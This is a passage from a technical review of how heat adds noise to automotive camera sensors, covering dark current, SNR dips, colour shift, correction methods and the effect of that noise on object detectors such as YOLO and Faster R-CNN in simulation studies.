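The third column gives the signal level at which signal equals noise. This level hardly changed up to 66 °C, then rose fivefold by 115 °C. Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and faintest usable signals, fell by a similar factor. DXOMARK puts the overall loss of SNR between 40 and 115 °C at 15 decibels.

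At an SNR of 1 the noise equals the signal, so the squared noise at 115 °C is 11.6², or about 134. Subtracting the signal's own shot noise and the noise already present when the chip was cool leaves about 119. The same calculation for 87 °C leaves about 8. The squared noise from heat therefore grew about 16-fold in 28 °C, doubling every 7 °C, as expected for the shot noise of a diffusion current. A fixed pattern from defect current would grow at the same rate, so the two contributions can't be separated using these figures.

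The silicon was 20 to 35 °C hotter than the air in the chamber. If the air around this sensor were as hot as the windscreen of the parked Cadillac in Colorado, 69 °C, its junction would be at about 100 °C, well into the range where noise climbs. AutoSens' *Challenges of Advancing Automotive Imaging*, an article by a manager at ON Semiconductor (now onsemi), states that car sensors spend more than 80% of their lifetime at junction temperatures of 80 °C or higher. Based on the table, the sensor that DXOMARK tested would need to be in air at about 53 °C or hotter for most of its life to match that. The article gives no measurements to support the figure, which seems high for cars in a temperate climate.

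### Why heat also affects the mid-tones

The simple calculation for a hot pixel predicts nearly all the harm in the darkest parts of the image. Real automotive sensors are also vulnerable at medium brightness because of how they capture a wide range of light in one frame.

*Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Velichko et al., 2020) describes a sensor from ON Semiconductor. Each pixel collects electrons in its photodiode. In brighter light the photodiode fills up, and the surplus electrons overflow into the floating diffusion, a small region where the pixel turns charge into voltage, and from there into a capacitor. After a single exposure of 16.6 milliseconds, the chip reads the photodiode charge and the overflow separately, then combines the two readings.

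Heat adds much more noise to the overflow reading than to the photodiode reading. To read the photodiode, the chip measures the floating diffusion just before and just after moving the electrons there, and subtracts one value from the other. This cancels any charge that leaked into the floating diffusion during the exposure. The chip can't correct the overflow this way, because the overflow mixes with leaked charge in the floating diffusion throughout the exposure and the chip can't measure the empty level first. Where the scene is just bright enough for the chip to switch to the overflow reading, the noise jumps while the signal stays about the same, so the SNR dips.

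Oh and colleagues count both random noise and fixed pattern in this figure:

total SNR = 20 × log₁₀ (signal / √(random noise² + fixed-pattern noise²))

The lowest values at the switch were as follows.

| Temperature | Lowest total SNR | Noise as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 32 dB | 2.5% |
| 60 °C | 31 dB | 2.8% |
| 80 °C | 29 dB | 3.5% |
| 100 °C | 25 dB | 5.6% |

Two photographs in the paper show what such a dip looks like. The white panel of a clock is smooth at 32 decibels and visibly grainy at 20 decibels. The grain appears in a fairly light part of the picture, where dark current would otherwise hardly matter.

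Oh and colleagues found that above 80 °C, DSNU in the floating diffusion was much larger than the shot noise of the leaked charge and limited total SNR. As with dark current in the photodiode, this happens because DSNU grows in proportion to the charge, while shot noise grows only with the square root of the charge.

The leak is also worse in the floating diffusion than in the photodiode because the floating diffusion needs a metal contact and is surrounded by strong electric fields. Oh and colleagues compared chips from three factories and found that DSNU rose exponentially with the field. If we subtract the squared noise at 25 °C, the table above implies that the noise due to heat roughly doubled between 80 and 100 °C, whereas ordinary defect current would nearly triple. *Reduction in Dark Current in Photodiodes* (Ülkü, Potztal and colleagues, 2026), a review partly by staff of the sensor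 maker ESPROS, explains that a current with an unusually weak dependence on temperature points to tunnelling, in which a strong field lets electrons pass through the energy barrier. This evidence is only suggestive because the SNR figures are rounded to whole decibels, but it agrees with the dependence on the field.

To weaken the field, the team used simulations to choose new doses of the implanted atoms, a different depth and doping for the trenches that separate the pixels' parts, and new heat treatments. They also moved the contact. At 80 °C and an exposure of 33 milliseconds, DSNU in one factory's chips fell by a factor of about 28. If the leak doubles every 7 to 12 °C, this reduction is equivalent to cooling the chip by 35 to 60 °C. The SNR figures above already include the improvement.

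The same recipe worked less well in another factory, where DSNU stayed far above the prediction. Oh and colleagues suspected that defects along the trench walls caused part of the excess, and they traced another part to the contact. A region with a contact had about four times the DSNU of a contact-free region 2.5 times its size. Two sensors of the same design can therefore behave differently when hot, depending on where they were made.

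### Smaller pixels and newer sensors

Carmakers want more pixels without a larger and more expensive chip, so pixels have shrunk from about 3 micrometres to 2.1. Smaller pixels could have made hot sensors perform worse, because a smaller photodiode holds fewer electrons and the sensor switches between readings at a weaker signal. Two companies report that they avoided this problem.

*Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Samsung sensor with a large and a small photodiode in every pixel. The small one gathers a tenth as much light and overflows into a capacitor, so the chip takes four readings and the SNR dips at three brightness levels. At a junction temperature of 105 °C, the SNR at the lowest dip is 25 decibels. Leakage at a contact again caused most of the DSNU in the overflow reading, and an extra surface treatment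 that repairs defects raised the SNR at the third dip to about 30 decibels. Yoo and colleagues calculated these SNR values from noise they measured in the chip, so the values depend partly on a model.

onsemi's own 2.1-micrometre sensors do better at the top of the range. Innocent, Velichko and colleagues, in *Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, measured an SNR of about 30 decibels at each switch up to 100 °C. The curves for 60 and 80 °C were almost identical. Only at 125 °C did DSNU in the floating diffusion exceed the read noise, and the lowest dip was then about 25 decibels.

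| Sensor | Exposure | Lowest SNR at a switch |
|---|---|---|
| ON Semiconductor, 3 µm (Oh and colleagues) | 16.6 ms | 25 dB at 100 °C |
| Samsung, 2.1 µm (Yoo and colleagues) | 11 ms | 25 dB at 105 °C |
| onsemi, 2.1 µm (Innocent and colleagues) | 10 ms | about 25 dB at 125 °C |

The shorter exposure explains some of the improvement from the first row to the last, because a pixel gathers 40% less leaked charge in 10 milliseconds than in 16.6. If leakage doubles every 7 °C, that reduction offsets about 5 °C of heating, so most of the 25 °C gain comes from the chip itself.

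Besides lowering leakage, designers need to control blooming at high temperature, when charge from a full pixel can spill into its neighbours and appear as coloured spots. In early samples, Innocent and colleagues prevented blooming by raising the voltages that control the overflow, but this increased the photodiode's DSNU, which is a problem in a hot chip. They then redesigned the path that carries the surplus charge away. At 125 °C the remaining blooming was well below 1%, which they regard as the threshold for excellent images, though the finished sensor still runs close to the onset of blooming at that temperature.

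The 25-decibel figure recurs because makers treat it as a target. Yoo and colleagues list a competing sensor from 2020 that reaches it at 100 °C and one from 2022 that gets 23 decibels at 105 °C. None of the three papers derives the target from an object detector's accuracy. The onsemi manager writes that typical competing sensors with two photodiodes drop to about 20 decibels when hot and that objects are harder to detect at that level, but names no sensor and reports no test of how detection changes with temperature. Innocent and colleagues say that most competitors don't publish results for 125 °C, so the published results don't show how the average camera on the road performs at that temperature.

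Designers are still working on the dips. In *An Area-Efficient Readout Circuit for a High-SNR Triple-Gain LOFIC CMOS Image Sensor*, Otani, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), from Ritsumeikan University and the sensor company Brillnics, attribute them to the high noise of the low-gain reading. They use a third reading at medium gain to bridge the gap between the other two. Their contribution is a circuit that takes all three readings in less space by sharing amplifiers and capacitors. The extra reading helps at any temperature but doesn't reduce the leak itself.

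In October 2025 Sony (2025) announced the IMX828, an 8-megapixel automotive sensor with a built-in circuit for sending images over a long cable. Other cameras use a separate chip for this. According to Tarantas News' *Sony IMX828*, the sensor works at up to 125 °C, and leaving out the extra chip saves power and makes the camera easier to cool. The module should produce less heat, but some of that heat is now generated on the same silicon as the pixels, so the effect on the junction temperature isn't clear. As with the AR0220, an operating limit of 125 °C doesn't guarantee image quality. The sensor can detect movement around a parked car while using less than 100 milliwatts, so the camera may be in use even when the car is parked in the heat.

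### Colour changes little

Oh and colleagues also measured how heat changes a sensor's response to light, testing one wavelength at a time from 390 to 1,100 nanometres. They used three samples each of the 3-micrometre sensor and a 2.2-micrometre one, and the two sensors behaved almost alike. With a filter that blocked wavelengths above 670 nanometres, sensitivity at 120 °C was only a few percent higher than at room temperature. At 940 nanometres, in the near-infrared, it was 1.46 times its room-temperature value.

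Red gained the most, followed by green and then blue, as predicted from how silicon absorbs light. The changes increased linearly with temperature except at 100 °C, a deviation the team couldn't explain.

To see how this affects a picture, they photographed a Macbeth chart, a standard card of coloured squares, at room temperature and again with the junction at 120 °C. The colour error rose from 10.2 to 11.2 ΔE, a measure of the distance between the photographed and true colours on a scale meant to match human vision.

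This is a small change, since about nine tenths of the error in the hot image was already there at room temperature, and Oh and colleagues found the tint hard to see. The rise of 1.0 doesn't strictly measure how far the colours moved, because a colour can move a long way and still be the same distance from its true value. But a large shift in one direction would have been visible on the chart's grey squares. In a camera that subtracts its black level correctly and blocks near-infrared light, heat should therefore affect colour much less than noise.

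### Where the noise begins to climb

The measurements above were made at 80 °C and higher. At 50 or 60 °C, whether a camera is safe from thermal noise depends on its settings. In *Stagioni* (2020), Kodukula, Katrawala and colleagues at Arizona State University used a heat gun to heat an AR0330, a 3-megapixel ON Semiconductor sensor of the kind used in smartphones. They took raw images in a dark room and tracked the temperature with a thermal camera. This is one of the few bench tests from outside the industry.

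The AR0330 corrects some of its own noise on the chip. The noise stayed nearly constant at low temperatures, then rose steeply as the sensor got hotter. The steep rise began at about 52 °C with a long exposure and high gain, the settings a camera uses in dim light, and at higher temperatures with shorter exposures and lower gain.

Kodukula and colleagues conclude that the on-chip correction loses control above this point. But such a bend would also appear without any correction, because a sensor has a roughly constant floor of read noise that hides thermal noise until the dark current has grown enough. Quadrupling the exposure time collects four times the dark charge, so the same thermal noise appears two doublings earlier, or about 14 °C lower if dark current doubles every 7 °C. Higher gain also makes the rise visible at a lower temperature, because it lifts the sensor's noise above any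 fixed noise added later in the electronics.

The 52 °C figure shouldn't be applied to car cameras, because the AR0330 isn't an automotive part and the thermal camera measured the outside of the package, which a heat gun can make hotter or cooler than the silicon. The dependence on exposure and gain applies more generally, so the temperature at which heat starts to matter in a car camera varies and is lowest at night. Some effect remains in daylight. In a pair of daytime photographs from the same study, the one taken with the hotter sensor is brighter and grainier.

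### What black-level subtraction leaves

Cameras correct for heat, but the noise figures for the AR0330 and for the sensor that DXOMARK tested come from chips that were already doing so. How much noise remains after correction depends on the method.

The most common correction method subtracts the average value of the shielded pixels from all the others. In DXOMARK's data, this kept the dark level in the raw images between 239 and 240 units from a junction temperature of 23 °C up to 87 °C, although dark current must have grown many times over. At 115 °C the level had fallen to 181 units, which suggests that the chip was subtracting too much.

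The error corresponds to about 6 electrons, which is invisible in a bright area. But a dark patch that gives 100 electrons under a green filter and 50 under a red one would lose 6% of its green signal and 12% of its red, so it would look slightly greenish after white balance. One possible cause is that the shielded pixels collected more dark charge than the rest of the chip, either because they were warmer or because the shield changes them.

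DXOMARK's maps of the dark signal became more uneven as the sensor warmed, with strong non-uniformity at 115 °C and an unexplained patch of lower values in the top left corner. Subtracting a single average black level leaves this unevenness in the image, along with the differences between neighbouring pixels and all the shot noise. It also can't restore the capacity that dark charge takes up. If a photodiode can hold 10,000 electrons and heat supplies 975, nearly a tenth of its capacity is unavailable for light.

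### Dark frames without a shutter

A dark frame can remove the differences between pixels, but a camera without a shutter can take a new one only when someone covers the lens. In *A CMOS Image Sensor Dark Current Compensation Using In-Pixel Temperature Sensors*, Abarca and Theuwissen (2023) instead calculated the dark frame, using the pixels themselves as temperature sensors.

Every pixel of this type already contains a transistor that passes its signal on. The chip sends two currents through it, one four times as large as the other, and measures how much the transistor's voltage changes:

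ΔV = n × (kT/q) × ln 4

where q is the charge of an electron and n a constant that depends on the manufacturing process. The difference is proportional to the absolute temperature T. After calibration, the thermometers were accurate to ±0.55 °C between −40 and 90 °C, and they took up no extra space.

The second ingredient is the relationship between temperature and dark current, which Abarca and Theuwissen had measured on the same chip beforehand. For the warmer part of the range they fitted

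dark current = 0.85 × exp(0.11 × T) electrons per second

with T in degrees Celsius, which doubles every 6.3 °C. Putting the measured temperatures into this formula and multiplying by the exposure time gives an artificial dark frame. To test it, they subtracted the artificial frames from real dark frames that they had taken with an external shutter closed.

| Temperature | Exposure | Median dark signal removed | Non-uniformity removed |
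|---|---|---|---|
| −30 °C | 10 s | 83% | 45% |
| 20 °C | 2 s | 82% | 55% |
| 50 °C | 1 s | 82% | 63% |
| 70 °C | 0.5 s | 80% | 64% |
| 90 °C | 0.1 s | 80% | 65% |

At 50 °C, the correction reduced the median from 300 electrons to 50 and the spread between pixels from 40 to 15. It cannot remove the shot noise of the original 300 electrons, which is about 17 electrons in a single frame, so random noise and the remaining pattern are about equally strong after the correction.

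About a fifth of the median remains because the artificial frames came out too dark. A temperature error of 0.55 °C changes the calculated dark current by about 6%, and the fitted curve was off by up to another 6%, so these two errors alone don't explain the gap. Abarca and Theuwissen also mention a leftover offset in the electronics and their use of the chip's average dark current for every pixel. Measuring the curve separately for each pixel would probably remove more of the pattern, but calibration would take much longer.

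The method would only partly solve the problem in the earlier example of a dark coat at 105 °C. The pixel collected 975 dark electrons and 100 from light, and even a mild pattern of 98 electrons lowered the SNR to about 1. Removing 65% of the pattern leaves 34 electrons. If the camera also corrects the mean level exactly, the SNR rises to 2.1, compared with 3.0 for perfect subtraction and nearly 10 for a cool sensor.

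No such test has yet used a car camera. The Delft chip has only 4,200 pixels, each 11 micrometres wide, and the exposures were at least several times longer than those used in traffic. The team tested only dark frames, at up to 90 °C. In these tests, the method kept working as the chip got hotter and removed a somewhat larger share of the pattern.

### Flat-field correction at several temperatures

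A camera can also store dark patterns in the factory. In flat-field correction, the manufacturer photographs darkness and an evenly lit surface with each camera, and the ISP then corrects every pixel separately:

corrected value = (raw value − black level − k × dark pattern) × sensitivity correction

The factor k scales the stored pattern to the current temperature and gain. In *Uniformity Correction of CMOS Image Sensor Modules for Machine Vision Cameras*, Becker and Lovas (2022) tested how well this works on Sony sensors for industrial cameras. For one sensor, the IMX265, they recorded dark patterns at five temperatures from 0 to 60 °C and five gains, averaging 4,000 images for each combination to cancel random noise.

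| Stored patterns | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One, at fixed strength | 90% removed | Pattern about eight times stronger than before |
| One, with adjusted strength | 91% removed | 25% removed |
| Five, blended to suit the conditions | 92% removed | 67% removed |

The first row shows that correction can increase non-uniformity. Becker and Lovas measured the fixed pattern at 45 °C and high gain, then subtracted it from images taken at 0 °C and low gain. The pattern in those images was much weaker, so the subtraction raised the non-uniformity from 3.2 to 26.4 units. A camera that stores a single dark frame from the factory may produce better images without subtracting it when conditions change.

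Adjusting the strength solves that problem but not another one, which is that the pattern changes its shape. If ρ is the correlation between the stored pattern and the present one, even a perfectly chosen strength leaves the share

√(1 − ρ²)

of the original non-uniformity. Between 45 and 60 °C at the highest gain, the correlation was 0.94, which leaves 34%. Between 45 and 0 °C it was 0.76, which leaves 65%. Blending several stored patterns works better because the result resembles the present pattern more closely.

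The method would probably work less well in a hot car at night than it did in these tests. The exposures were mostly shorter than a millisecond, so little dark charge could build up and much of the pattern came from the readout electronics. Becker and Lovas treated the pattern as independent of exposure time, and in most of their comparisons it was. But in one case at 50 °C and low gain, the non-uniformity rose by half when they lengthened the exposure from 0.5 to 2 milliseconds. In an exposure of 10 or 30 milliseconds at 100 °C, dark charge would dominate, and a stored pattern would have to follow a much steeper rise.

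The calibration and computation required also limit this correction. Each camera needs its own patterns, so a manufacturer would have to hold every unit at several temperatures and take thousands of images. The processor must recalculate millions of values whenever the temperature or gain changes noticeably. To reduce this work, Becker and Lovas suggest estimating the right correction strength from the camera's shielded pixels, which adds only about 1% to the data it reads.

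### Correcting the colours

Oh and colleagues state that automatic white balance and temperature-adjusted colour matrices can completely remove the tint they found. A colour matrix is a set of nine numbers that the ISP uses to convert raw red, green and blue values into standard colours. The camera would store one matrix for a cool sensor and one for a hot sensor, and blend them according to the measured temperature. If red sensitivity has risen by 5%, the hot matrix gives red 5% less weight.

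They don't demonstrate the correction, but it should work for a change this small and regular. It would not remove the tint caused by an incorrect black level. It would also leave an error if the camera's filter lets some near-infrared light through, because the hot sensor's extra response to that light depends on the light source. A matrix that is right for sunlight, which contains plenty of near-infrared, would be slightly wrong for white LED lamps, which emit almost none.

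### Cooling, throttling and shorter exposures

No calculation can remove shot noise, so cooling the sensor is the only complete remedy for dark current. Ülkü and colleagues report that cooling a silicon photodiode with a thermoelectric cooler, a small electric heat pump, cuts dark current about tenfold for every 15 °C. That is the rate for diffusion near room temperature, but starting from 105 °C, the diffusion formula gives only a fourfold to fivefold reduction for the first 15 °C. The cooler also needs power and gives off heat of its own, which has to escape from a small module behind a hot windscreen.

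Throttling is a cheaper option that reduces the work of nearby electronics so that they produce less heat. Kodukula and colleagues studied sensors with an image processor stacked directly beneath the pixels. In their simulation, switching off a processor that used about 2.5 watts cooled the sensor by 13 °C within 20 milliseconds, because the thin silicon loses its extra heat to the package almost at once. Pausing for one frame of 33 milliseconds cooled the sensor from 87 to 74 °C. The camera could then take a cleaner picture and resume processing. Pausing skips frames, so they also propose temporarily moving the work to a processor elsewhere in the device instead.

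If dark current doubles every 7.2 °C, a drop of 13 °C divides it by about 3.5 and its shot noise by nearly 2. The team had no configurable stacked sensor, so they checked the simulation on other chips. When they reduced the power of an ordinary camera sensor from 250 to 150 milliwatts, it cooled from 35.0 to 31.6 °C, and about 30% of that drop came within 30 milliseconds. A mobile processor cooled by 15 °C when they turned off an object detector that used 3 watts. *Dynamic Temperature Management of Near-Sensor Processing for Energy-Efficient High-Fidelity Imaging*, the journal version of the study, reports the same measurements.

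The quick gain would be much smaller for most car cameras. The simulated sensor cooled by 5.5 °C for each watt removed. An AR0220 uses 0.424 watts in total, so at that rate switching it off would cool it by little more than 2 °C. Throttling a separate processor in the same housing would help more slowly, as the whole module cooled. Neither measure affects heat from the sun and the cabin.

A hot camera could also shorten its exposure, but this reduces the light collected by the same factor as the dark charge, so it doesn't help in a dim scene. Halving the exposure in the example of the dark coat leaves 50 electrons from light and about 488 from heat, and even with perfect subtraction the SNR drops from 3.0 to 2.2. Brighter scenes have light to spare, but a short exposure can miss lamps that are on. Many traffic signals and tail lights use LEDs that flash too fast for the eye to notice, and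 a lamp appears off if the exposure falls between two flashes. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, the sensor caught every lamp only when the exposure was longer than the time from one flash to the next. For a lamp that flashes 100 times a second, that means at least 10 milliseconds, regardless of the sensor's temperature.

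## Simulation studies: how noise changes hits, misses and false alarms

Detectors find fewer objects in noisy images and are likely to miss small, distant and dark ones first. In a simulation that added dark-current noise to street images, the strongest noise cut average precision by 42% for pedestrians and 48% for cars. The simulation used preset noise levels, so its results relate accuracy to noise rather than temperature. How much noise a hot sensor adds to the final image depends heavily on the camera's gain, which is highest at night.

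### Why faint objects lose the most

A detector recognises a pedestrian partly by contrast, for example along the edge between a coat and the road. As a simple model, suppose that it compares the average brightness of n pixels just inside the outline with that of n pixels just outside. If the true difference is C and each pixel has random noise σ, the difference between the two averages has a noise of σ × √(2/n). The edge therefore stands out by

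edge strength = C / (σ × √(2/n))

With a noise of 20 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, a nearby pedestrian with 200 pixels along the outline and a contrast of 10 has an edge strength of 5. At ten times the distance, the outline has only about 20 pixels and the strength drops to 1.6. If the distant pedestrian also wears a darker coat that reduces the contrast to 4, the strength drops to 0.6, and the edge is weaker than the noise.

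A real network combines many such cues and learns from its training images how much weight to give each one. Training only on clean images does little to teach a network to average out noise, so it may respond to grain as if it were texture. Noise can also create false edges. Detectors score thousands of candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them background. If noise made one background patch in 10,000 look like a pedestrian, a false alarm could appear every few frames.

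The scores in this table are invented. They show how a detector might score five pedestrians and three patches of background when a cool camera and a hot camera photograph the same scene.

| Contents of the box | Score, cool camera | Score, hot camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby pedestrian, light coat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Nearby pedestrian, dark coat | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Pedestrian at medium distance | 0.80 | 0.58 |
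| Distant pedestrian, light coat | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Distant pedestrian, dark coat | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Shadow on a wall | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Bush | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Signpost | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the cool camera's detector finds all five pedestrians without a false alarm. The hot camera's detector misses the two distant ones, so recall falls from 1.00 to 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 recovers one of them without adding a false alarm. Lowering it to about 0.30 recovers the other, but the detector then also mistakes the shadow and the bush for pedestrians. Recall returns to 1.00, but two of the seven detections are false, so precision is 0.71.

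AP falls by only 6%, although a car with a fixed threshold of 0.50 misses 40% of the pedestrians it detected with the cool camera. In the hot camera's list, the four highest scores still belong to pedestrians, and the fifth pedestrian comes after two background patches, so AP is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.94, compared with 1.00 for the cool camera.

Benchmarks are designed to count such low-scoring detections. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) keeps every box with a score above 0.001. Computing AP requires the whole list, but a car could not brake for every box with such a low score. To find out how many pedestrians a car would miss, testers would also have to report recall and false alarms at the threshold the car uses.

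Choosing a lower threshold for hot cameras would be easier if a given score meant the same in every image. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of its boxes with a score of 0.6 are right. Mahin and Das (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained several detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores matched correctness best in YOLO-family detectors, which find all objects in a single pass over the image. The study didn't test sensor noise, but if the result also held there, lower scores from a YOLO detector would be a fairly reliable sign that its boxes were less likely to be right.

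### Dark-current noise on street images

In *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a camera that checks its own image quality and changes its settings when this would help a detector. They first needed to know how blur and noise affect detection, so they added controlled amounts of both to street images from KITTI and the similar Udacity dataset, and to 1,000 pictures of a simulated village. Before doing so, they removed images that already had visible blur or noise.

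The researchers modelled the shot noise of dark current for a sensor at 330 kelvin (57 °C) and an exposure of 0.1 seconds. They amplified this noise to standard deviations of 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. When they mixed all types of noise, they drew the temperature at random from 27 to 57 °C and the exposure from 2 milliseconds to 1 second.

Wischow and colleagues tested YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. They used both detectors as supplied, without retraining them on noisy images. For the curves that combine noise with motion blur, they added dark-current and read noise. The results below are for the sharpest images.

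| Noise level | AP for cars, YOLOv4 | AP for pedestrians, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 24.0% |
| 15 | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 14.1% | 20.4% |
| 25 | 13.9% | 19.7% |

More than half of the loss occurs by level 5, which suggests that even mild noise is harmful. However, the results for cars make the size of this and other individual drops less certain than the overall decline. In slightly blurred images, AP for cars was 22.1% at level 1, 22.4% at level 5 and 17.2% at level 25. From level 5 upwards, YOLOv4 did better on slightly blurred cars than on sharp ones. Wischow and colleagues comment that it is hard to tell what such networks learn. Another possible cause is that they sorted the results by estimated blur. Noise distorts that estimate, so some images may have ended up in the wrong blur group.

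In one simulated scene, YOLOv4 gave two cars confidence scores of 0.53 and 0.97 when the image was clean. With noise of 20 and a motion blur of 3 pixels, the scores fell to around 0.25, so a threshold of 0.50 would have discarded both detections.

The team also tested YOLOv7, a later detector, on cars with motion blur in four directions. With 3 pixels of blur, its AP was 50 to 51% without added noise and 42 to 45% at noise level 25, a loss of 10 to 17%. YOLOv4 lost 22% on slightly blurred cars, so YOLOv7 seems to tolerate noise somewhat better.

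Wischow and colleagues conclude that detectors are much more sensitive to motion blur than to noise. In their pedestrian results, AP fell from 33.9% to 9.3% under the heaviest blur, but only to 19.7% under the heaviest noise. The YOLOv7 results also support this conclusion, since the detector lost between 14 and 46% of its AP under 21 pixels of blur, depending on the direction. But when YOLOv4 detected cars, the heaviest noise reduced AP more than the heaviest blur did, to 13.9% rather than 18.4%. Any such ranking also depends on how much blur and how much noise the testers choose to compare.

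### From a noise level to a temperature

Because the team amplified the noise to preset levels, level 25 does not mean 57 °C or any other temperature. A rough conversion is possible with the earlier example of a pixel at 105 °C, which collects 975 dark electrons with a shot noise of 31 electrons. Suppose that the pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and that the camera maps this range evenly onto 0 to 255. Then

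noise level = noise in electrons × gain × 255 / 10,000

Without amplification, 31 electrons of noise correspond to a noise level of 0.8. At a total gain of 32, the most that the AR0220 can apply, they correspond to 25, the highest level in the study. At the same gain but 35 °C, the dark shot noise is 1.1 electrons, or a level of 0.9. Noise from a hot sensor could therefore be nearly harmless by day but match the highest level in the study at night, when the gain is higher. Cameras also brighten shadows with a tone curve, which would further raise the noise there.

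The model also leaves out fixed patterns, because Wischow and colleagues assume that calibration removes most of them. But Oh and colleagues found that fixed patterns exceeded the shot noise of leaked charge in an automotive sensor above 80 °C. A fine-grained fixed pattern may affect a detector much as random noise does in a single frame. The difference could matter more over several frames, because a false alarm caused by random noise is likely to vanish in the next frame, so tracking software can discard it. A false alarm caused by a fixed pattern can persist while the background behind it stays similar.

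The team tested the detectors on greyscale images, so the results don't reflect the coloured noise that white balance and demosaicing (filling in each pixel's missing colours) produce.

### When a hot camera is also out of focus

Direct sun can heat the sensor and deform the parts that hold the lens at the same time, so Wischow and colleagues combined dark-current noise with defocus. They tested whether self-monitoring could still identify the camera's condition with both faults present, but did not run the detectors on this combination.

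Their blur estimator is a neural network that predicts the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that the camera preserves at each size of detail. A value of 1 means the camera keeps all the contrast, and 0 means the detail is lost. The error on Udacity images in this table is the average difference between the estimated and true MTF values, in percentage points.

| Added noise | Defocus of 3 pixels | Defocus of 11 pixels | Defocus of 21 pixels |
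|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| 25 | 24.1 | 62.5 | 76.9 |

The estimator detects defocus by the absence of fine detail. Noise enters after the lens, so the lens doesn't blur it, and it adds fine grain where detail is missing. As the noise grows, the estimates approach those for a perfectly sharp image. At the worst setting, the error rises from 1.4 to 76.9 points, with most of the increase occurring by a noise level of 10. A camera that relied on such an estimator could therefore report good focus when heat had put it out of focus.

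Noise is easier to estimate than blur. The noise estimator was more accurate on images with at least 3 pixels of defocus than on images with none, because almost all the fine detail left in the defocused images was noise. Wischow and colleagues therefore recommend measuring noise first and trusting the blur estimate only if the noise is low.

For noisier images, their remedy is to blur the picture again by a known amount. The extra blur suppresses the grain, the network estimates the total blur, and the software divides out the part it added:

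original MTF = total MTF / MTF of the added blur

If the added blur alone would preserve 80% of the contrast and the filtered picture has kept 60%, the original blur must have preserved 75% (0.60 / 0.80). In one of the team's examples, the true value was 0.75, and the network estimated 0.54 from the noisy picture and 0.70 with the extra filter. With an added blur of 7 pixels, the average error ranged from 2.5 to 12.1 points across noise levels of 10 and 25.

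The team tested the remedy only on motion blur of up to 11 pixels, so it may work less well on the strong defocus that caused the largest errors. It also corrects only the diagnosis, because the software filters a copy of the picture and the detector still uses the noisy, unfocused original.

### Trading noise for blur

Once software has estimated the camera's condition, it can change the exposure and gain. In the simulated scene with two cars, Wischow and colleagues made the exposure four times as long and cut the gain to a quarter. Noise fell from 20 to 5, motion blur grew from 3 to 12 pixels, and the scores rose from about 0.25 to about 0.5. On a small robot in a dim car park, their software instead cut the exposure by about half and doubled the gain, and AP for cars rose from 47.5% to 60.6%. With the camera's automatic control, which kept lengthening the exposure to brighten the picture,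 AP was only 26.1%. Each of these AP figures is based on about 200 cars.

*JOCA* (2025), which optimises camera hardware and settings together for a detector, reports a similar effect in simulated scenes with strong noise. An earlier method lengthened the exposure to reduce noise, and the added motion blur made detection worse. *JOCA* instead shortened the exposure, raised the gain and chose larger pixels.

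A hot sensor benefits less from a longer exposure than these results suggest. Wischow and colleagues ignore the growth of dark charge with exposure time because it was small in their setting. If all the noise in the two-car scene were dark shot noise, four times the exposure would double that noise in electrons. With a quarter of the gain, noise in the picture would then fall from 20 to 10, rather than to 5. A fixed pattern in the dark charge would quadruple in electrons, so the lower gain would leave it as strong as before.

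### Why combined faults do not simply add up

Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) classified 30 sources of disturbance to car cameras in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*. They simulated two that are always present, obstruction of the view and distortion by the windscreen, separately and then together. The combined loss in detection did not equal the sum of the separate losses.

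The detection threshold helps explain why the combined damage from two faults can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and each fault lowers every score by 0.15. A pedestrian with a score of 0.70 is still detected under either fault alone, at 0.55, but is missed when both faults lower the score to 0.40. A pedestrian with a score of 0.60 is missed under either fault alone, at 0.45, so adding the separate test results counts this miss twice, while the combined test counts it once. Whether the combined damage is more or less than the sum therefore depends on how many objects start out near the threshold.

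The same happens to AP in the results for noise and motion blur. For pedestrians, 27% of the original AP remained under the heaviest blur and 58% under the heaviest noise. Multiplying the two shares predicts that 16% would remain under both, and the measured figure was 15%. For cars, multiplying predicts 35%, but the measured figure was 52%, the same share that remained under noise alone.

These results do not establish a general rule for combining faults. Heat can cause noise, fixed patterns and defocus at once, and a warm windscreen may add distortion. Testing each fault separately could give a misleading estimate of their combined effect, so engineers would have to run the detector on images that contain all of them.

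### A sensor that its own processor heats

*3-D Stacked Image Sensor With Deep Neural Network Computation* (2018), by Amir and colleagues, includes temperature directly in its calculation. They designed a sensor that stacks the pixels, memory and a neural network processor. Running part of the network in the stack reduces the data the chip has to send, but the processor's heat reaches the pixels.

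Amir and colleagues linked models of the processor's power use, the resulting pixel temperature, and the noise at that temperature. In their simulations, more computing in the stack raised the temperature and the noise, and the network then classified fewer images correctly. They did not heat a real chip and measure its errors.

The task was also classification, in which the network labels a whole image. Detection is probably more sensitive to noise, because it depends on objects that may cover only a few hundred pixels. Amir and colleagues found that it was often more efficient to run only the network's early layers in the stack, which would also limit the heat.

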